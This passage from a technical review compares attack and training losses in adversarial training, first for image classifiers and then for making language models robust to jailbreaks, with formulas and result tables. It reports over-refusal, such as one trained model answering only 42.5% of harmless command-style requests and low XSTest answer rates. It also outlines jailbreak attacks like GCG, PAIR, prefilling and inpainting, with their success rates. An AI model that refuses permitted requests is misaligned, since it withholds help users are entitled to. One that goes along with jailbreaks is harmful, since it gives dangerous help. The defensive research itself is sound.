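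| Dataset and network | Method | Clean | PGD-40 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 28 layers | TRADES | 84.33% | 55.92% | 55.19% |
| | PSAL | 86.07% | 57.12% | 55.66% |
| CIFAR-10, 70 layers | TRADES | 85.34% | 57.90% | 57.05% |
| | PSAL | 86.63% | 59.01% | 57.46% |
| CIFAR-100, 70 layers | TRADES | 60.56% | 31.39% | 29.93% |
| | PSAL | 62.25% | 34.11% | 30.63% |
| SVHN, 34 layers | TRADES | 93.03% | 61.01% | 57.84% |
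| | PSAL | 94.31% | 63.12% | 58.08% |

PSAL raised clean accuracy by 1.3 to 1.7 points without losing robustness. Its lead in robust accuracy was only 0.2 to 0.7 points under AutoAttack, compared with 1.1 to 2.7 under PGD, a weaker test that makes the lead look larger than it is. As in TRADES, the attack maximises the same penalty that the weights are trained to minimise, so these gains come from changing the shared loss rather than from separating the losses.

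### Why separate losses do not restore consistency

With two classes, an exact margin attack finds the lowest signed score in the allowed set. If the training loss $\phi$ never increases with the score, its value there is also its highest value in the set:

$$\phi\Big(\min_{\delta\in S} s(\delta)\Big) = \max_{\delta\in S}\,\phi\big(s(\delta)\big).$$

The left side is the objective with separate losses, and the right side is the objective with a shared loss. They are equal for every network and every image, so one is consistent exactly when the other is. Pairing a margin attack with cross-entropy training therefore fails on the coin-toss distribution, just as standard adversarial training does. Changing the training loss, for example to a ramp, fixes this.

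A separate attack loss could still be useful in that case. The ramp is flat at zero once the signed score exceeds 1, so PGD on the ramp cannot move away from a confidently classified image. The margin loss has the same exact solution, but its slope with respect to the score is never zero.

With more than two classes, the two objectives can differ, but the counterexample still applies. If the coin-toss distribution has extra classes that never occur, and the classifier gives them very low logits, the cross-entropy under an exact margin attack again approaches $\ln 2$ while the attack succeeds on every image. No classifier can achieve an average cross-entropy below $\ln 2$ under this attack, because the highest margin losses for the two labels always sum to at least zero.

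If zero robust error is attainable, however, the pair is consistent for any number of classes. The exact margin attack finds a misclassification on every image that has one, and cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2$ there, so bringing the training loss to zero brings the robust error to zero. The same is true of cross-entropy as a shared loss, so consistency gives no reason to prefer either option in these two cases. The separate objective gives a tighter upper bound on the robust error, since cross-entropy at the margin attack's perturbation cannot exceed its maximum over the allowed set. But a tighter bound does not by itself mean that training finds a more robust network.

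It also remains open how well a gradient-based attack performs with more than two classes. Mianjy and Arora ask whether there is a simple, principled lower bound on the 0-1 error in this setting. An attack that targets only the most likely wrong class can miss another wrong class that it could have reached. Targeting each wrong class in turn avoids this, but their convergence proof does not cover such an attack on a nonlinear network.

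### Alternating best responses

Even with a suitable loss, alternating between attack and training can fail to converge. Balcan and colleagues study a linear classifier where the attack and training share a hinge loss, and each responds optimally to the other's last move. They call a feature non-robust if the attack can shift it by at least its average value. Suppose a feature averages $+0.01$ for one class and $-0.01$ for the other, and the attack can shift it by 0.02. If the feature's weight is positive, the attack moves the first class's average to $-0.01$, and retraining makes the weight zero or negative. If the weight is now negative, the next attack moves that average to $+0.03$, and retraining makes the weight positive again.

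In a simulation with many such features and one robust feature that was correct 70% of the time, this procedure produced 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Balcan and colleagues then substituted the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss and minimised the result directly, which gave 70% clean accuracy and 70% robust accuracy.

The cause is that the weights respond fully to a fixed attack. The choice of attack loss doesn't matter here, since every decreasing loss gives the same perturbation for a linear two-class model. On two MNIST digits, the procedures were about equally robust when the weights took one gradient step per attack, as they do in ordinary adversarial training. The robust accuracy of the alternating procedure fell by about 10 points with two steps and by almost 20 with three.

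Single gradient steps have better guarantees, but they can be slow. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) studies linear models with cross-entropy as the shared loss, on data that a linear classifier can separate even under attack. It proves that gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the direction with the largest robust margin. After $t$ steps, the error in the direction is of order $\ln\ln t/\ln t$, which is still about 0.19 after a million steps. For any given number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss remains above a fixed positive value, and the loss can rise again infinitely often.

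## How are the two losses chosen when language models are trained adversarially?

Most adversarial training of language models aims to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get harmful help from a model that normally refuses to give it. An attack on an image classifier can make the one right answer less likely, but a language model can respond safely in many ways, so the attack usually picks one harmful answer and makes it more likely. The weights are trained to make that answer less likely and a refusal more likely, while still answering ordinary requests well.

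*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this targeted attack with the untargeted one in the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues. The difference matters because a model can fail to refuse without doing harm, for example by writing nonsense.

### The loss terms side by side

Let $h$ be the probability that the model gives the chosen harmful answer to the perturbed prompt, and $r$ the probability that it gives a chosen refusal. Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *HarmBench*, uses the losses

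$$L_{\text{attack}} = \log h, \qquad L_{\text{train}} = \underbrace{-\log r}_{\text{toward}}\ \underbrace{-\log(1-h)}_{\text{away}}\ +\ L_{\text{utility}}.$$

The toward term rewards the refusal and the away term penalises the harmful answer. The utility term is ordinary cross-entropy on good answers to harmless requests. Like the clean term in TRADES, it contains no perturbation, but it uses different inputs from the other two terms.

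The attack loss, $\log h$, and the away term, $-\log(1-h)$, both rise with $h$, so the same perturbation maximises both. If giving the harmful answer counts as the wrong class in a two-class problem, they are respectively the reflected cross-entropy and cross-entropy that Mianjy and Arora studied. The attack loss stays steep when the harmful answer is unlikely, while the away term is almost flat there.

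R2D2's attack leaves out the toward term, although that term also depends on the perturbation. R2D2 therefore resembles MART, whose attack maximises only part of the training loss.

Later methods vary the losses and what the attack may change:

- Continuous adversarial training (CAT), by Xhonneux and colleagues, perturbs the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent the words of the prompt inside the model. Their second method, CAPO, attacks in the same way but needs no utility data.
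- Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations that the model computes in its inner layers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a targeted version.
- *MixAT* (2025) perturbs the embeddings of prompts that have already been reworded to get a harmful answer.
- Distributional adversarial training (DAT), by Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, perturbs the embeddings of a much more varied set of prompts.

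| Method | Attack loss | Training terms that contain the perturbation | Term for ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | $\log h$ | $-\log r-\log(1-h)$ | Cross-entropy |
| CAT | $\log h$ | $-\log r+\log h$ | Cross-entropy |
| CAPO | $\log h$ | Squared loss on a gap between $\log r$ and $\log h$ | None |
| LAT, targeted | $\log h+\log(1-r)$ | $-\log r-\log(1-h)$ | Cross-entropy or KL |
| LAT, untargeted | $-\log r$ | $-\log r-\log(1-h)$ | Cross-entropy or KL |
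| MixAT | $\log h$ | $-\log r+\log h$ | Cross-entropy |
| DAT | $\log h-\log r$ | $-\log r+\log h$ | KL |

The KL terms in the last column penalise deviations from the original model's predictions on ordinary requests. In CAT and MixAT, the attack maximises only the away term. The attack in Targeted LAT uses both the refusal and the harmful answer, with their roles swapped, but its loss still differs from the training loss.

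Only DAT's formula uses exactly the same loss for the attack and the weights, which is the targeted margin between the harmful answer and the refusal. However, Hu and colleagues also say they compute this loss with CAT, whose attack raises only $h$, so it is somewhat unclear which attack they ran.

### Why the choice can matter

If the model could give only these two answers, $h$ and $r$ would add up to 1 and every attack loss in the table would favour the same perturbation. A real model can give many other answers. Suppose an attack can choose among three perturbations:

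| Perturbation | $h$ | $r$ | $\log h$ | $\log h+\log(1-r)$ | $-\log r$ | $\log h-\log r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.85 | **−2.30** | −4.20 | 0.16 | −2.14 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.10 | −2.53 | **−2.63** | 2.30 | **−0.22** |
| C | 0.001 | 0.05 | −6.91 | −6.96 | **3.00** | −3.91 |

The attack in R2D2, CAT and MixAT selects A, where the model still refuses 85% of the time. Targeted LAT and the formula in DAT select B, which nearly removes the refusal and keeps the harmful answer fairly likely. The untargeted attack selects C, where the model hardly ever refuses but also almost never gives the chosen harmful answer. The other 95% of its answers may be nonsense, or they may be harmful in different words, and none of these losses measures the difference.

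Xhonneux and colleagues mention that the toward term could instead use an attack that lowers the probability of the refusal. They also suggest computing a separate perturbation for each term, but leave both ideas to future work because a second attack would need more computation.

### Two forms of the away term

CAT trains the weights to lower $\log h$, while R2D2 trains them to lower $-\log(1-h)$. If the probability $h$ of the harmful answer falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, CAT's term drops by 6.9 and R2D2's by only 0.001. CAT therefore keeps rewarding the model for suppressing an answer that it already almost never gives. R2D2's term has the steeper slope when the harmful answer is likely. At $h=0.9$, the slope with respect to the log-odds of that answer is 0.9 for R2D2's term and 0.1 for CAT's.

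Robey and colleagues' argument for using upper bounds in training favours R2D2's form, because $\log h$ is never positive and so cannot bound the error from above. In practice, however, Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2's form gave a considerably worse trade-off between robustness and usefulness, and they could not find a model that had both. With CAT's form, the away term tended to dominate training and some models stopped answering harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs to keep either adversarial term from going too low.

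Other experiments do not settle which form is better. Sheshadri and colleagues used R2D2's form and obtained a robust model that still answered nearly all harmless requests. Hu and colleagues kept CAT's form but removed the cut-offs, which they say improved robustness. None of these papers has a table in which only the away term changes.

CAPO replaces both adversarial terms with a single squared loss. If $r_0$ and $h_0$ are the original model's probabilities on the unperturbed prompt, the loss is

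$$\left(g-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad g=\log\frac{r}{r_0}-\log\frac{h}{h_0}.$$

With $\beta=0.25$, the training target is $g=2$, where the refusal has become about 7.4 times more likely relative to the harmful answer. The squared loss also penalises values above 2, which limits how far the model moves from the original. But this means that when $g$ is above 2, the attack can lower the training loss. If $g$ is 3 and the attack reduces it to 2.5 by raising $h$, the loss falls from 1 to 0.25.

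### From optimised prompts to embeddings

R2D2 trains on text that an attack called GCG has optimised to make the harmful answer likely. Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to a model with 7 billion weights and measured a GCG success rate of 5.9%, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, the most robust alternative of that size. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without R2D2. R2D2 helped less against attacks that differed from GCG, such as PAIR, which searches for natural rewordings.

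The small drop on MT-Bench did not reveal how often the R2D2 model refused harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as the harmful ones in the training data, and the model answered only 42.5% of them. It refused a request for a story when it was worded as a command but not when it was worded as a polite question. The utility term had preserved performance on requests like those in its own data, but the toward term had trained the model to refuse requests written in a commanding style.

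Perturbing embeddings is much faster than searching through text. Xhonneux and colleagues calculated that CAPO needed 299 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2. The perturbed embeddings generally match no real text, so it was unclear whether training on them would protect against real prompts. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) says later theory about in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from its prompt, helps explain why it does. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also describes the standard objective as an adversarial loss plus a utility loss, so this basic design remains in use.

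Xhonneux and colleagues tested CAT and CAPO on several small models, with 40 harmful requests for each attack. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Model and training | GCG succeeds | PAIR succeeds | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, original | 70% | 27.5% | 100% | 38.9% | 5.76 |
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 5% | 15% | 100% | 38.3% | 4.64 |
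| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% | 37.5% | 4.58 |
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 40% | 97.5% | 69.4% | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% | 67.3% | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% | 67.2% | 7.53 |

CAT and CAPO use the same attack loss but different training losses. CAPO was clearly better on Phi-3-Mini, but on Gemma the two were close, apart from a five-request difference under the GCG attack. These differences may not come from the training loss alone, because CAPO also trained for 20 passes through its data instead of five, used smaller perturbations and had no utility data.

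A cleaner experiment removed the attack and kept CAPO's training loss. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 points on Phi-3-Mini, a change of one request each. With the attack, it fell by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 on Phi-3-Mini. The training loss alone therefore gave no protection against GCG. Training with a one-step attack reduced GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, slightly more than with the ten-step attack, but lowered the score on ARC-Easy, a general-ability test, by two more points.

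### Targeted and untargeted attacks on activations

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Llama 3 8B. Their baseline used the toward and away terms on unperturbed prompts, with a KL term for ordinary requests. They compared this with training that added targeted perturbations of both the embeddings and the activations, and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Measure | Original | Refusal training without an attack | With targeted perturbations |
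|---|---|---|---|
| GCG succeeds | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR succeeds | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling succeeds | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

Here, the training loss achieved much of the gain in robustness even without adversarial perturbations during training, except against PAIR. Adding the perturbations reduced every attack's success rate further but lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points.

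Sheshadri and colleagues also changed the attack's objective. Their untargeted version was optimized only to stop the model from refusing, without steering it towards a harmful answer. Compared with the targeted version, it gave similar or slightly worse robustness under most test attacks, but much worse under GCG and prefilling. It damaged general performance less than the targeted version did, but more than refusal training without an attack.

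This is direct evidence that the attack loss can matter, and it fits the example above, in which the untargeted attack wastes its perturbation on answers that are not harmful. It does not prove that the targeted loss gives a better trade-off, because the targeted version was more robust but also less capable, and a larger perturbation might have moved the untargeted version in the same direction. GCG also has nearly the same objective as the targeted training attack, so testing with it favours the targeted version. But real attackers share that objective, so the advantage is more relevant than if the objective were peculiar to one test. In image classifiers, where both kinds of attack aim at the same error, changing only the attack loss usually had a small effect.

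### The same losses with different perturbations

MixAT keeps CAT's losses but changes the attack. Half of its training batches start from a reworded harmful prompt and half from the original prompt, and the attack then perturbs the embeddings in both. A variant called DualAT also uses both kinds of prompt but perturbs only the original ones. PAP-AT uses only the reworded prompts.

*MixAT* evaluates these methods and earlier ones with the same tests on Zephyr 7B. The first column of results gives the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeded. XSTest contains 250 harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse. MT-Bench scores are out of 100.

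| Training | At least one attack succeeds | XSTest requests answered | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.8% | 56.2% | 61.4 |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% | 56.1% | 50.2 |
| LAT, KL term | 97.5% | 93.2% | 55.4% | 62.1 |
| LAT, cross-entropy term | 52.5% | 38.4% | 22.9% | 54.4 |
| CAT, short training | 75.0% | 45.6% | 56.2% | 57.4 |
| PAP-AT | 77.5% | 94.0% | 56.4% | 54.1 |
| DualAT | 22.5% | 47.2% | 56.1% | 54.2 |
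| MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | 55.8% | 54.3 |

The last four methods use the same loss terms, yet their worst-case attack success rates range from 15% to 77.5%. Training against embedding attacks or rewording alone did not work well, but training against both protected against most attacks. MixAT's worst-case attack success rate roughly doubled on both Zephyr and Llama 3 when the adversarial examples were generated once, on the original model, instead of throughout training. The kinds of changes the attack could make and whether it was rerun as the weights changed had large effects, even though the loss stayed the same.

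The two LAT rows use different loss terms for ordinary requests. With the KL term, the model answered far more harmless requests, but at least one attack succeeded on almost every harmful one. With cross-entropy, the model was more robust, but its MMLU score fell to about the level of random guessing. The loss may not explain all of this difference, because LAT was hard to tune in these experiments and other settings can also greatly change the balance between robustness and answering harmless requests. On Llama 3, the LAT model that its developers released had a worst-case success rate of 40%, while a model retrained with their public code and the same type of KL term had 67.5%. The retrained model also answered more XSTest requests, 84.4% compared with 63.6%.

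Random variation is another obstacle. Repeating the attacks three times on the same CAT model gave worst-case success rates of 70%, 40% and 55%. The models from three MixAT training runs all had a worst-case rate of 12.5%, but they answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the XSTest requests. MixAT's advantage over CAT in robustness is much too large to be explained by this variation. Its apparent advantage in answering harmless requests is less certain. A ten-point difference between two attack losses would be hard to detect with 40 prompts and a single run.

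### Changing the data

Hu and colleagues gave their CAT baseline the same KL term, optimiser settings and number of weight updates as DAT. The main difference was that DAT trained on prompts from a diffusion language model, which can work backwards from a harmful answer to varied prompts that might lead to it. The team tested Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests from a different collection.

| Training | At least one attack succeeds | XSTest requests answered | MMLU |
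|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| CAT | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| LAT | 94% | 44.4% | 61.9% |
| MixAT with GCG prompts | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| DAT's prompts without perturbations | 88% | 53.6% | 64.4% |
| DAT | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |

Models trained with CAT and DAT answered the same share of harmless requests, but the worst-case attack success rate was 52 points lower with DAT. Removing the perturbations eliminated that gain, so both the varied prompts and the perturbations were necessary. In another comparison, raising the number of generated prompts per harmful request from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of the strongest test attack from 54% to 22%, while the share of harmless requests answered stayed at about 40%.

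That strongest attack, called inpainting, generates prompts by the same method that DAT uses for its training data. It succeeded on 88% of requests against CAT and 32% against DAT. CAT was already robust to the other four attacks, which succeeded on at most 13% of requests, compared with at most 8% against DAT. Most of DAT's advantage therefore comes from a test that resembles its training data, although the harmful requests were different. The result shows how much the data can matter when the losses are nearly the same, but it does not compare a shared attack loss with a separate one.
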